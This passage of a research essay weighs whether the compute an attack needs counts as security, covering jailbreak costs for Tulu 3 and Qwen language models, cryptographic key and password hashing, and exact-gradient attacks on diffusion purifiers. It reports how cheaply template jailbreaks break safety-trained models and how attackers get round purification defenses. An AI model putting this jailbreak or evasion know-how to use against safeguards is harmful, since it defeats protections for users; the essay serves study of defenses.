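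Four of the models are successive training stages of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Their compute to 50 percent risk on the larger benchmark, in TFLOPs, was:

| Training stage | Gradient | Refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers (SFT) | not reached | not reached | 52.4 |
| Training on preferences (DPO) | 521.2 | 79.9 | 40.9 |
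| Training on checkable tasks (RLVR) | 503.6 | 72.4 | 25.7 |

Breaking the final RLVR model takes about 504 TFLOPs with the gradient attack and about 26 with templates. An attacker who only wants the harmful answer will use templates, so the model's work factor is at most about 26 TFLOPs. The last stage of training changed the compute needed for the gradient attack very little, but it cut the compute needed for the template attack, and with it the model's protection, by more than a third.

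Larger models showed the same imbalance. In the Qwen2.5 family, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters multiplied the compute needed for the gradient attack by 20, but for the template attack by only 2.8. Training a Qwen3 model for safety slightly raised the compute needed for the template attack, from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, but made the gradient attack easier. The gradient attack did not reach 50 percent success on the original model, but it did at 189 TFLOPs on the safety-trained one. On that model, the compute needed for a single attack also varied by a factor of about five depending on the kind of harmful request.

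An attacker may be able to avoid the heavy computation altogether. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the gradient attack on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and used the resulting prompts on a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. This took far less computation than attacking the larger model directly, but the attack was much weaker. The prompts succeeded on 15 percent of requests, and the success rate levelled off early, so more computation on the small model would probably not have helped much.

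### What the computation costs in money

Suppose a graphics processor sustains 100 TFLOPs per second and rents for $1 an hour. The gradient attack on the RLVR model then takes about 5 seconds and costs 0.14 cents per request. Templates take a quarter of a second and cost 0.007 cents. Only half the requests succeed at this point, so each success costs twice as much.

Ehghaghi and colleagues report considerably longer running times. One run of the gradient attack over 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on a single L40S processor, depending on the model, or 54 to 180 seconds per request. At the same rental price, each request costs 1.5 to 5 cents. The template and refinement attacks took half an hour to an hour per run, or 9 to 18 seconds per request, which costs at most half a cent.

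The difference is partly because a full run allows ten attempts and does not stop at 50 percent risk. Processors also rarely reach their full speed when generating text, and Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that FLOPs leave out limits such as memory bandwidth. Some of the counts also look low. A single template attempt on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 32 TFLOPs by the cost formula and the paper's average text lengths, which is already more than the 26 reported for reaching 50 percent. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude.

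Even the highest of these sums would not deter someone who wants one harmful answer. The estimated cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger would raise the cost of the gradient attack from 5 cents to about $5 if it needed the same number of attempts. These costs matter mainly to people who attack in bulk. A million requests at 5 cents each would cost $50,000. A spammer who earns a cent from each would lose money, but they could switch to templates for $5,000 or less. To make the cheapest attack cost $500 per request, a defender would have to raise its cost about 100,000-fold. The largest increase from model size in these experiments was 20-fold, and it applied to the most expensive attack.

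Counting human effort could change this assessment, because inventing a new attack may take a person weeks. Ehghaghi and colleagues don't count that labor, and they used three existing attacks without adapting them to any defense. Adapted attacks would probably need less computation per request but more human work beforehand.

### Comparing defenses on the same budget

If an evaluator attacks every defense with 100 PGD steps, the attack on a slow defense uses far more computation than the attack on a fast one. Someone who counts the computation an attack requires as security would want to give both attacks the same amount instead.

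Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2020), in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations*, made such a comparison on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8/255. Their defense splits the picture into small patches and describes each by its strongest features. It drops 95 percent of these at random and rounds off the rest, and a second network then turns the result into an input for the classifier. They estimate the cost of an attack as

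cost = K × steps × restarts × random runs

where K is the cost of one backward pass and the random runs are those that the attacker averages over (EOT). K was 5.4 times as high for their defense as for three adversarially trained networks. They attacked those networks with 100 steps and 50 restarts, which comes to 5,000 backward passes. The default attack on their own defense used 20 steps, one restart and 40 random runs, or 800 passes. At 5.4 times the price, these cost as much as 4,320 passes through the simpler networks, so the budgets were roughly equal.

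The defense kept 61.28 percent robust accuracy under the strongest white-box attack, which calculated gradients through nearly all of it, while the three adversarially trained networks kept between 42 and 46 percent. On those results alone, the new defense would be far ahead for the same amount of computation. But Bakiskan and colleagues also built a variant of their defense whose second network had learned to reproduce the original picture, attacked the variant, and used the resulting pictures against the real defense. This lowered the real defense's robust accuracy to 39.53 percent, below all three adversarially trained networks.

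This stronger attack used a BPDA-style approximate gradient, calculated only through the classifier, so the attacker avoided the computation that made K so high. The formula still counts 5.4 units for each pass, which probably overstates the computation used. The defense therefore did slightly worse than its competitors against what was likely a smaller compute budget.

Bakiskan and colleagues then tested whether more computation would strengthen this attack, increasing one setting at a time. Robust accuracy fell to 38.93 percent when they raised the steps from 20 to 100, to 39.25 percent when they raised the random runs from 40 to 100, and to 39.38 percent when they used ten restarts. Up to ten times as much computation lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points, whereas changing the type of attack had lowered it by almost 22.

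Whether a defense can score higher just for being slow depends on the unit used to measure the attacker's budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) also evaluate classifiers on fixed budgets, but count forward and backward passes through the model regardless of how long each takes. They choose combinations of attacks for three budget levels and show that larger budgets give tighter estimates of robustness. Under one measure of how much an attack changes the input, their combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on 8 of 13 defenses with 4,000 passes and on all 13 with 12,000. A purifier gains nothing from being slow under this rule, because a pass through a hundred denoising steps counts the same as a pass through a small network. If the budget were in FLOPs, as Ehghaghi and colleagues propose, the same purifier would face far fewer attack steps and could score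 higher for that reason alone. Whether that higher score is useful depends on whether real attackers have the same budget and no attack that needs less compute.

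## The case that only proven or fast-growing hardness counts

Almost all encryption in everyday use would fail against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If the computation an attack requires never counted as security, online banking would have to be called insecure. But nobody would call a bank's website secure if breaking into it took an afternoon on rented graphics processors. The middle position therefore gives a defense credit for the computation an attack requires only if that amount vastly exceeds what the defender uses, and only if there are good grounds to believe that no easier attack exists.

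### Adding a bit to the key

An encryption key is a string of random bits. An attacker who knows everything except the key can try every possible value, and each extra bit doubles the number of values. At a trillion keys per second, the search takes:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 hours |
| 57 bits | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 40 hours |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38,000 years |
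| 112 bits | 5.2 × 10³³ | 160 trillion years |

AES, the most common cipher, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and in 14 rounds with a 256-bit key. The longer key adds 40 percent to the user's work, which the user hardly notices, but makes the attacker's search 2¹²⁸ times as long.

Cryptographers call a setting of this kind a security parameter. The defender can also raise it as hardware gets cheaper. A computer a thousand times as fast cancels about ten bits of security, and the defender can add ten bits with almost no extra computation.

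In formal definitions of security, an attacker is efficient, or "polynomial-time", if the number of computing steps stays below some fixed power of the parameter n, such as n³. A chance of success is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1 divided by every fixed power of n. With n = 100, for example, 1/n³ is one in a million, while the chance of guessing a 100-bit key at the first attempt is about one in 10³⁰. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of breaking it.

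"Every attacker" includes those who use cleverer methods than trying all the keys. Cryptographers usually address them with a conditional proof that anyone who breaks the scheme could also solve a particular mathematical problem. They assume that the problem is hard because many people have tried and failed to solve it quickly. In this debate, "proven" hardness nearly always means hardness that follows from such an assumption.

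A purifier's closest equivalent to key length is its number of denoising steps, and every added step slows the defender as well as the attacker.

### Paying once, or once per guess

Passwords are a harder case for the middle position, because their security relies on an amount of computation that doesn't grow exponentially. A website can store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. The hash is a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but practically impossible to reverse. At login, the site hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who steals the hashes has to guess a password, hash the guess and look for a match.

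NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards agency's rules for online accounts, state that password hashing is meant to make each password guess require more computation. They advise websites to make hashing require as much computation as they can without hurting performance, and to increase the amount as computers improve.

The idea dates from 1979, according to *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* (2021). Older methods such as BCRYPT and PBKDF2 repeat a hash many times, but an attacker can build custom chips that do this very cheaply. Newer methods also require a lot of memory, whose cost is harder to reduce. Biryukov, Dinu and colleagues describe one of them in *Argon2 Memory-Hard Function for Password Hashing and Proof-of-Work Applications*. Argon2 fills memory with 1,024-byte blocks and computes each new block from the previous one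 and another, earlier block. An attacker who saves memory by discarding blocks has to recompute them when they are needed again.

*On the Economics of Offline Password Cracking* (2020) models the attacker's cost for one guess as

cost = τ × cost of one hash step + τ² × cost of one memory block

where τ is the number of steps. The square appears because the attacker has to hold τ blocks for τ units of time. If the website doubles τ, the user waits twice as long, but the memory part of the attacker's cost quadruples. With BCRYPT or PBKDF2, the attacker's cost would only double.

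For a typical server, Biryukov and colleagues suggest settings that make each password hash take half a second on four processor cores and use 4 gigabytes of memory. A login requires one hash. An attacker who tries a billion passwords on the same machine needs about 16 years, or six days with a thousand machines. The attacker can't reuse this work on other accounts, because the site mixes a different random value, the salt, into each password before hashing it.

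The attacker's disadvantage is therefore the number of guesses, which depends on the user. If the password is among the thousand most common, the search takes at most eight minutes. Hashing makes each guess slower but doesn't add guesses. A longer password usually adds guesses, and NIST requires at least 15 characters when an account has no other protection. Under NIST's rules for recovery codes, a code with at least 112 bits of randomness needs only an ordinary hash. A shorter code needs a salt and a slow password hash, which partly makes up for a secret that is too short to be safe by itself.

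A defender can also check in advance whether requiring more computation per guess would help. *Towards a Rigorous Statistical Analysis of Empirical Password Datasets* suggests comparing the share of passwords an attacker cracks with a given number of guesses to the share cracked with half as many. If the shares are nearly equal, doubling the computation per guess would protect hardly anyone.

Some designs require more computation to reject a wrong password than to accept the right one. In the classic version, called pepper, the site mixes a small random number into the password and doesn't store it. To check a login, it tries the possible numbers one after another. The correct password produces a match about halfway through on average, but the site can reject a wrong one only after trying every number. *Cost-Asymmetric Memory Hard Password Hashing* (2022) finds that pepper doesn't combine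 well with memory-hard hashing and proposes a replacement with the same asymmetry. An attacker nearly always has to do the larger amount of computation, because most of their guesses are wrong.

Supporters of purification can't use this comparison to show that a merely linear cost is respectable security, because the two attackers learn different amounts from a failed attempt. A wrong password reveals nothing about how close it was, so the attacker has to keep guessing. A gradient gives the direction of improvement for every pixel at once, which is why PGD needs only tens or hundreds of steps to search a space of allowed pictures far larger than any list of passwords.

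### A classifier protected by signatures

Garg and colleagues carried the cryptographic definition over to classifiers. Their version is a game:

1. The defender trains a classifier on random examples.
2. The attacker receives a new example with its correct label. The attacker may also query the classifier and draw more examples.
3. The attacker returns an altered example and wins if it differs from the original in at most b positions, the classifier labels it wrongly, and the classifier doesn't flag it as tampered with.

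A classifier is computationally robust with risk R if no efficient attacker wins with probability more than negligibly above R. The lowest possible risk is the ordinary error rate, because an attacker can return an example unchanged and win if the classifier already misclassifies it. This definition allows adversarial examples to exist for every input, as long as efficient attackers can't find them.

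To show that this is possible, Garg and colleagues start with any classifier that has adversarial examples and add a digital signature to its inputs. A signer uses a private key to compute the signature, a short string, from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. No efficient attacker can produce a valid signature for a new message without the private key.

Each input in their construction consists of a picture, a signature for that picture and the public key. The key is encoded with an error-correcting code, which spreads it over many positions so that small changes can't turn it into a different key. The new classifier checks the signature, flags the input if the check fails, and otherwise passes the picture to the old classifier.

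An efficient attacker who alters the picture needs a new signature and can't forge one. Replacing the public key with the attacker's own would make signing easy, but the code ensures that this requires more changes than the game allows. An attacker with unlimited computation can try every possible signature until one fits, and inserting it takes few changes because signatures are short.

Suppose the old classifier is wrong on 5 percent of clean pictures, an attacker can fool it on 90 percent by changing 10 bits, and a signature has 400 bits. The unlimited attacker wins at least 90 percent of the time by changing 410 bits, but the efficient attacker wins only about 5 percent of the time, even when allowed thousands of changes, provided the encoded key is long enough. The classifier contains no secret, so the attacker gains nothing by reading its weights, and the construction satisfies Kerckhoffs'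 principle.

A self-driving car can't refuse to label a suspicious road sign, so Garg and colleagues also built a version that always answers. Inputs of class 1 carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs of class 0 carry an invalid one, and the classifier answers 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker would have to damage every copy to turn a 1 into a 0, which takes too many changes. Turning a 0 into a 1 requires forging a signature, which only an attacker with unlimited computing power can do. Efficient attackers almost never succeed, while an unlimited one succeeds on half of all inputs, which makes the classifier no more accurate than random guessing.

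These constructions prove that a classifier can have adversarial examples that no efficient attacker will find, but they do so by authenticating the input, without making the classifier better at recognizing pictures. Each example in the first construction comes with its own new key pair, so anyone can sign any picture with a new key. Only the limit on the number of changes prevents this, and a real attacker might ignore that limit. Giving the private key to a trusted camera would fix this, but the camera would also sign its photograph of a stop sign that somebody had altered with stickers. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have this kind of computational robustness.

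Garg and colleagues also prove a converse. Suppose unlimited attackers beat a classifier noticeably more often than efficient ones do, and an efficient program can generate the pictures it classifies. Then the classifier can serve as a source of puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. Each puzzle asks for an adversarial example for a particular picture. Modern cryptography depends on the existence of such puzzles, though Garg and colleagues leave open whether they are enough to build its basic tools. Anyone who claims that a purifier has adversarial examples that no efficient attacker could ever find is therefore also claiming that the purifier is a source of such puzzles, and needs evidence that they are hard. The theorem doesn't cover the weaker claim that an attack takes too long on current hardware.

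### When limited attackers do just as well

For some kinds of data, a defender can't rely on the attacker's computational limits at all. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, study inputs whose n coordinates are statistically independent, like separate coin tosses, and measure a change by the number of altered coordinates.

Earlier work had shown that if a classifier makes errors on some fixed share of such inputs, nearly every input lies within about √n changes of an error. This is because in high dimensions, almost every point is close to any region that isn't very small. With 10,000 coordinates, √n is 100, or 1 percent of the input, and with a million it is 1,000, or 0.1 percent. The theorem multiplies these figures by a constant. These proofs showed only that the errors exist, so a defender could still hope that finding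 them would take exponential time.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody ended that hope with a polynomial-time attack that changes about √n coordinates and almost always succeeds. They adapted it from attacks on coin-tossing protocols, in which several parties contribute to a random outcome and a cheater steers it by altering a few contributions. Here the contributions are the coordinates, and the outcome is whether the classifier makes an error. The attacker only needs to query the classifier, query the correct labels and draw new inputs, so making the gradient hard to compute would not stop the attack. A similar attack replaces about √m of the m training examples with other correctly labeled ones.

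The result means that a defender can't just assume that finding adversarial examples is hard. In some settings it provably isn't, so the defender has to explain why images are different. The result doesn't apply directly to photographs, because neighboring pixels are strongly related and the usual limit is on how far each pixel moves, not on how many pixels change. It also doesn't contradict the signature construction, where the coordinates are far from independent because the signature depends on the picture.

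Computational limits can also work against the defender by making a robust classifier hard to learn, and this hardness gives no protection against an attacker. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a task for which an ordinary classifier is easy to learn and a robust one exists. A modest number of examples is enough in principle to identify the robust classifier, but any algorithm that learns from statistical averages of the data, as most common methods do, needs exponentially many steps to find it.

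### Hard in the worst case

It may seem that theory has already settled the matter in the defender's favor, because finding adversarial examples for neural networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, prove this for ReLU networks, which consist of additions, multiplications by constants and the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). Their results use four classes of problems:

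- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding them takes longer. A large sudoku is an example.
- NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for all.
- Σ₂ᴾ (the second level of the "polynomial hierarchy") contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply?" Computer scientists believe that some of these would stay hard even for a machine that solved NP problems instantly.

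Attacking a network is in NP because anyone can check a proposed adversarial example by running the network on it. It is NP-complete because a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. With inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", because it is 1 only if both are 1, and 1 − a computes "not a". So one can build a network that outputs "truck" when a given formula is true and "cat" when it is false. Finding an adversarial example for a "cat" input then means finding values that make the formula true, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

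Training a robust network is even harder than attacking one. The defender must find weights that keep the answer the same for every allowed change, which is Σ₂ᴾ-complete even for a single picture. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why researchers keep breaking new defenses.

Counter-Attack reverses the asymmetry by running an exact attack on each picture that arrives, meaning one that finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. It flags the picture if an example exists within the limit. Suppose an attacker has turned a cat picture into a nearby picture that the network calls a truck. The original is just as close to the altered picture, so the search finds a change of label and the altered picture is flagged. No attack within the limit can succeed. An attacker who exceeds the limit has to find a misclassified picture whose neighbors all receive the same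 wrong label, which is again Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Running the defense is only NP-hard, so in the worst case the attacker now has the harder problem.

Marro and Lombardi also show that no defense can gain more than one level in this way. If a classifier runs in polynomial time, attacking it is never harder than NP. By this measure, adding steps to a purifier doesn't make the attacker's problem harder as long as the purifier still runs in polynomial time.

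None of this protects a typical network, because NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Assuming that P and NP differ, no algorithm solves every instance quickly. The networks in the proof encode logical formulas, and Marro and Lombardi chose them without regard to whether training would produce similar ones. An attacker also doesn't need to solve every instance, since fooling a network on a third of its pictures is enough.

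Marro and Lombardi's own experiments show how much longer it can take to find the nearest adversarial example than to find one almost as near. They trained 18 small networks, half on handwritten digits and half on CIFAR-10, and used an exact solver to find the nearest adversarial example for about 2,300 pictures per network. This took about 45,000 core-hours, including test runs and some ordinary attacks, or roughly one core-hour per combination of picture and network. They then ran seven ordinary attacks with fast settings on a single desktop computer, which took about eight hours in all, or 0.7 seconds per combination. The best result for each picture was on average only 4.65 percent farther from the original than the true nearest example for digits, and 2.04 percent farther for CIFAR-10.

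The comparison leaves out the 12 to 16 percent of cases in which the solver failed to find a proven optimum, and the ordinary attacks may do worse on those. The networks were also tiny, with at most about 80,000 parameters. Still, fast attacks came close to the optimum on a problem that is NP-complete in general. The hour per picture also raises doubt that the exact form of Counter-Attack is practical for large networks.

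### What extra computation can buy

Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, ask how the attacker's and defender's resources together determine who wins. They let the attacker submit any input, with no limit on how much it has been changed, and let the defender flag suspicious-looking inputs. A transferable attack produces inputs that every defender up to a certain size mostly misclassifies and can't distinguish from natural ones. An adversarial defense is a published classifier with a flagging rule that no attacker up to a certain size can beat.

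Every classification task that a learner can solve efficiently has either a transferable attack or a defense, provided that the stronger side has about the square of the weaker side's resources. If the weaker side can run a million operations, for example, the stronger side needs about a trillion. The proof sets up a game between all small attackers and all small defenders. Each side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes a few of these small programs, and a program of the larger size can carry out the whole mixture. If the attackers have the advantage in the game, their mixture is a transferable attack, and if the defenders do, theirs is the defense.

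The theorem doesn't determine which side wins on a given task, and cryptographic hardness can favor the attacker. Gluch and Goldwasser describe a task in which each input contains a public key, a bit and an encrypted copy of that bit, and the correct label is the bit inside the encrypted copy. A classifier can learn to read off the unencrypted bit. The attacker replaces that bit with a random one, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Without the private key, no efficient defender can decrypt the copy to find the right label or notice the substitution.

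Their results on generative tasks, where a question can have many correct answers, are closer to purification. They build a task around a long calculation that parallel computing can't speed up. Each question gives one stage of the calculation, and a correct answer must be a sufficiently later stage. The attacker feeds a published model its own answers until it reaches a stage that the model can't continue from, then submits that stage in encrypted form so that it doesn't stand out. Any fixed model within the training budget fails in this way. A defender who computes after receiving the question can continue from the attacker's stage using only about the square root of the training budget, even against attackers whose resources match that budget.

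Gluch and Goldwasser regard such defenses as the formal counterpart of purification and other methods that do extra computation on each input. The theorem shows that this kind of computation can make a system more robust than any fixed model. But in their task, the defender wins by working out a correct answer, and the attack is hard because the calculation itself is hard. Nothing comparable is known for denoising a photograph, and the test-time defenses that Croce and colleagues re-examined mostly increased running time without improving robustness.

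### Three tests for a defense

The middle position sets three tests for a defense that claims credit for the cost of attacking it.

The defense must have a setting that raises the attacker's computational cost much faster than the defender's. Lengthening a key raises the attacker's cost exponentially, and memory-hard hashing squares part of it. A large but fixed ratio is weaker evidence, because an attacker can overcome it by renting more machines or waiting for better ones. The obvious test for a purifier is to increase the number of denoising steps and measure how both costs change.

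The computation needed to break a defense has to be measured using the most efficient attack known, and people with the right skills need to have looked for more efficient ones. The Argon2 document by Biryukov and colleagues is a good model because it lists the best known saving for each variant, measured as a reduction in chip area multiplied by time. The saving is a factor of 1.33 for the main variant when it passes over the memory several times, about 2.1 when it makes one pass, and 5 for a more vulnerable variant with one or two passes. The document also cites a proof that no attack on the one-pass form of that vulnerable variant can save more than a factor proportional to m^0.25, where m is the number of memory blocks. At 2 gigabytes, that factor is about 38, ignoring the constant. A website can therefore allow for the shortcuts when it chooses its settings. Designers of purifiers have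 generally had no such list, and attackers have already used approximate gradients and substitute models to avoid calculations that take a lot of compute.

A defense needs **average-case hardness**, which means that the attacker's problem is hard for nearly all the inputs the system will meet. Random keys meet this requirement because almost none are easier to find than others. Passwords chosen by people don't, which is why a slow hash can't protect a common one. The NP-completeness of attacking ReLU networks isn't enough either, because it only shows that the problem is hard in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi note that average-case proofs are very difficult to obtain except in special cases. For classifiers, the clearest example of average-case hardness is still the construction that adds signatures.

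One objection is that these tests are too strict to be useful. No image classifier without signatures is known to pass all three, and a cost that fails them may still deter a spammer. Someone who holds the middle position can agree that such a cost is worth reporting, just as safes are rated by how many minutes they resist a break-in. They would state it as a price, with the date and the name of the attack, and would not count it toward robust accuracy.

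The tests also cover cases that Nasr and colleagues left open, such as a defense that a large cluster would need a year to break for each input. Its robustness depends on whether the defender could increase the attack time to a thousand years without making the system a thousand times slower.

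## How much an exact gradient costs

In a 2020 paper, Mitch Hill and coauthors called exact gradients through a purifier infeasible. Six years later, Hill helped Du and colleagues calculate them through a 1,500-step purifier of the same kind, on graphics processors with 12 GB of memory. The main difference is that the attackers no longer stored values they could recalculate. Better hardware explains little of the change, because research labs already had 12 GB cards in 2020.

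### Memory for the whole chain

*DiffAttack* reports how quickly the values stored for ordinary backpropagation fill the memory of a 49 GB GPU. The test computed gradients for 16 CIFAR-10 images at once, either storing the whole chain or rebuilding it one step at a time.

| Denoising steps | Whole chain: memory | Whole chain: time | One step at a time: memory | One step at a time: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
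| 5 | 14.5 GB | 0.45 s | 2.8 GB | 0.44 s |
| 10 | 23.7 GB | 0.83 s | 2.7 GB | 0.85 s |
| 20 | 38.8 GB | 1.80 s | 2.8 GB | 1.82 s |
| 30 | did not fit | – | 2.9 GB | 2.67 s |
| 1,000 | did not fit | – | 3.9 GB | 85.8 s |

With a batch of 16 pictures, each extra step added between 1.2 and 1.8 GB of memory, so a chain of 30 steps would have needed at least 50 GB. For a single picture, each step adds roughly 0.1 GB, so 100 steps would need about 10 GB plus room for the networks, and the same card could hold that. The failure at 30 steps was therefore partly due to the batch size. DiffPure's own network may need more memory than the one in this test.

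Exact gradients take more memory for longer chains and larger images. Du and colleagues tried ordinary backpropagation through the energy-based purifier for one CIFAR-10 image on a 16 GB GPU, and ran out of memory after 150 of the chain's 1,500 steps. If 150 steps roughly filled the GPU's memory, the full chain would need around 160 GB.

Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, study small changes to a photograph that stop other people from training an image generator on it. A purifier can remove these changes, so the person protecting the photograph is in the attacker's position. They report that for pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, the purification model takes up 2 GB of memory, and calculating a gradient through five of its denoising steps needs up to 25 GB. At that rate, 100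 steps would need about 460 GB. Yang and colleagues chose to attack the denoising network at single time steps instead of differentiating through the chain.

### Solving a second equation

The adjoint method, which Nie and colleagues used to test DiffPure, treats denoising as an equation that describes how the picture changes over time, which the computer solves approximately in small steps. Leaving out the random noise, the method uses two equations:

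picture: dx/dt = f(x, t)

gradient: da/dt = −a × ∂f/∂x

Here x is the image at time t, f is its rate of change, and a is the gradient of the loss with respect to x. The attacker purifies the image, keeps only the purified image and the gradient with respect to it, and then solves both equations backwards in time. The first equation recovers the image at each earlier time, and the second uses that image to update the gradient. If the process is random, the attacker replays the same noise in reverse. The memory needed for network values does not grow with the number of steps.

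The weakness is that solving an equation backwards in finite steps doesn't exactly retrace the forward run. For example, if a number shrinks in proportion to its size, dx/dt = −x, one step of length 0.1 takes it from 100 to 90. A step back adds a tenth of 90, which gives 99. After 100 steps forwards and 100 back, the number is about 37 instead of 100. Steps a tenth as long bring it back to about 90 over the same time, but take ten times the computation. DiffPure's equation behaves differently, but the same kind of error can make the attacker calculate gradients at pictures the purifier never produced.

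The method also needs an equation to solve, so *DiffAttack* points out that it doesn't apply to purifiers defined as a series of separate steps. Yang and colleagues note that it saves memory but not time.

### Recomputing one step at a time

Gradient checkpointing reproduces the forward run exactly. The attacker saves the input to each denoising step and discards the network's intermediate results. During the backward pass, they rerun each step from its saved input just before computing its derivative. Researchers had used this technique to train deep networks since at least 2016, six years before DiffPure.

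Suppose a purifier has four steps, and each one squares its input and adds a random number. The input is 3 and the random numbers are −7, −1, −8 and 1, so the chain runs 3, 2, 3, 1, 2. The attacker saves the first four of these values and the four random numbers. To keep things simple, let the loss equal the final value, so the gradient starts at 1. The backward run goes from step 4 to step 1:

| Step | Saved input | Saved random number | Recomputed output | Derivative (2 × input) | Gradient so far |
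|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | −8 | 1 | 6 | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| 1 | 3 | −7 | 2 | 6 | 48 × 6 = 288 |

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies the same four derivatives and also gets 288. In this example the derivative follows directly from the saved input, so the attacker doesn't need the recomputed output. But a real denoising step runs a network with many layers, and its derivative depends on values inside all of them. The attacker reruns the step to recreate those values, then deletes them before moving to the next step. Memory therefore holds the internal values of one step at a time instead of all four.

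The saved pictures take little memory. A CIFAR-10 picture takes about 12 kilobytes at four bytes per value. Saving 1,500 pictures and their noise takes 37 megabytes, less than the internal values of a single step take in the DiffAttack test. Du and colleagues move them to the computer's main memory, so they don't use space on the graphics processor.

The gradient is exact only if the rerun matches the original run. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports faults in all earlier checkpointing code for diffusion purifiers. One fault comes from a popular library for solving these equations, which stores the time in a different number format from the one the attacker's code may use. This creates a tiny rounding difference at each step, and the differences add up. At DiffPure's usual length, the error in the gradient was as large as the gradient itself. A smaller fault, which changed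 the gradient by less than 0.01 percent, arises when the graphics software picks a different calculation routine for the rerun. Some purifiers also use the original picture to guide each denoising step, and earlier code ignored the part of the gradient that passes through this guidance.

### The extra time

Let F be the time for one forward pass through the purifier. A backward pass takes about 2F, so ordinary backpropagation takes about 3F. Checkpointing adds one more forward pass, spread over the backward pass, which brings the total to about 4F. The attack should therefore take about a third longer. If a backward pass took only as long as a forward pass, the attack would take 50% longer.

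Du and colleagues found that the time doubled on the energy-based purifier, and they attribute this to recomputation. Recomputation alone could double the time only if the backward run took no time. The rest of the increase probably comes from moving saved images between main memory and the graphics processor and from setting up the calculation again at every step. With only one tiny image to process, the graphics processor has little computation to overlap with these delays.

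In the DiffAttack test, by contrast, rebuilding the chain took at most about 2 percent longer. *DiffAttack* attributes this to the backward run being much slower than the forward run, but at the usual ratio between them, rebuilding should still have added a noticeable amount of time. The two measurements fall on either side of the expected one-third increase, and neither increase would stop an attacker with enough compute for an ordinary gradient.

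The adjoint method should take about as long as checkpointing, since it also re-evaluates the network at every step of the backward run. On the same hardware, Du and colleagues needed 23 minutes per image for the adjoint attack and 18 for the exact one. They acknowledge that larger batches would speed up the adjoint attack slightly. Nie and colleagues adopted the adjoint approximation to save memory, but in this test it was no faster than an exact calculation that needs about as little memory.

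A surrogate attack proposed by Lee and Kim took only about 4 minutes. It replaces the purifier with a coarser version that removes the noise in fewer, larger steps. With 10 steps instead of 100, the chain is short enough for ordinary backpropagation. The gradient is exact for the coarse purifier but only approximate for the real one, and the attack left robust accuracy about 8 percentage points higher than an attack using the exact gradient did.

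### Attack steps and random runs

An attack needs many gradients. The number of times it runs the denoising network forwards is

network runs = attack steps × random runs × denoising steps

Checkpointing doubles this count, and the backward passes come on top.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, complain that earlier tests of DiffPure economized on the wrong things. Some used approximate gradients. Another used checkpointing to get the full gradient but took too few attack steps or averaged over too few runs. Their own attack takes 200 steps with 20 runs each, which is a lot of computation:

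| Attack | Attack steps | Random runs | Denoising steps | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, DiffPure | 200 | 20 | 100 | 400,000 |
| Li and colleagues, shortened purifier | 200 | 20 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Du and colleagues, DiffPure | 100 | 20 | 100 | 200,000 |
| Du and colleagues, energy-based | 100 | 20 | 1,500 | 3,000,000 |
| Kassis and colleagues, DiffPure | 100 | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

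Li and colleagues say that attacking the shortened purifier takes about as much computation as AutoAttack. The energy-based purifier needs by far the most network runs, yet Du and colleagues attacked it in 13 minutes per image, less time than attacking DiffPure takes, presumably because the energy-based purifier's network is much smaller.

More computation eventually stops making an attack stronger. When Li and colleagues doubled the random runs to 40, or the attack steps to 400, robust accuracy changed by less than 0.4 percentage points, well within the variation between repeated tests. Many attacks could also stop early. In an example from Du and colleagues, the loss levelled off after about 20 of the 100 steps.

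The time an attack takes also depends on how the attacker schedules the random runs. They are independent of one another, but standard attack software carried them out one after another. Kassis and colleagues run them side by side. On an A100, a data-center processor with 40 GB of memory in this case, one attack step against DiffPure took:

| Random runs side by side | Time per attack step | Time per run |
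|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 s | 17 s |
| 10 | 17 s | 1.7 s |
| 128 | 53 s | 0.4 s |

Ten runs at once take no longer than one because a single small image leaves most of the processor idle. Doing 128 runs one after another would take 36 minutes per attack step, 41 times as long as doing them together.

With checkpointing, the card has enough memory for at most 128 runs side by side. With ordinary backpropagation, at roughly 10 GB per picture, it would hold about three. Besides making the gradient possible on a small card, checkpointing frees memory for the attacker to do many runs at once, which can save far more time than the recomputation adds.

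### Minutes and dollars per image

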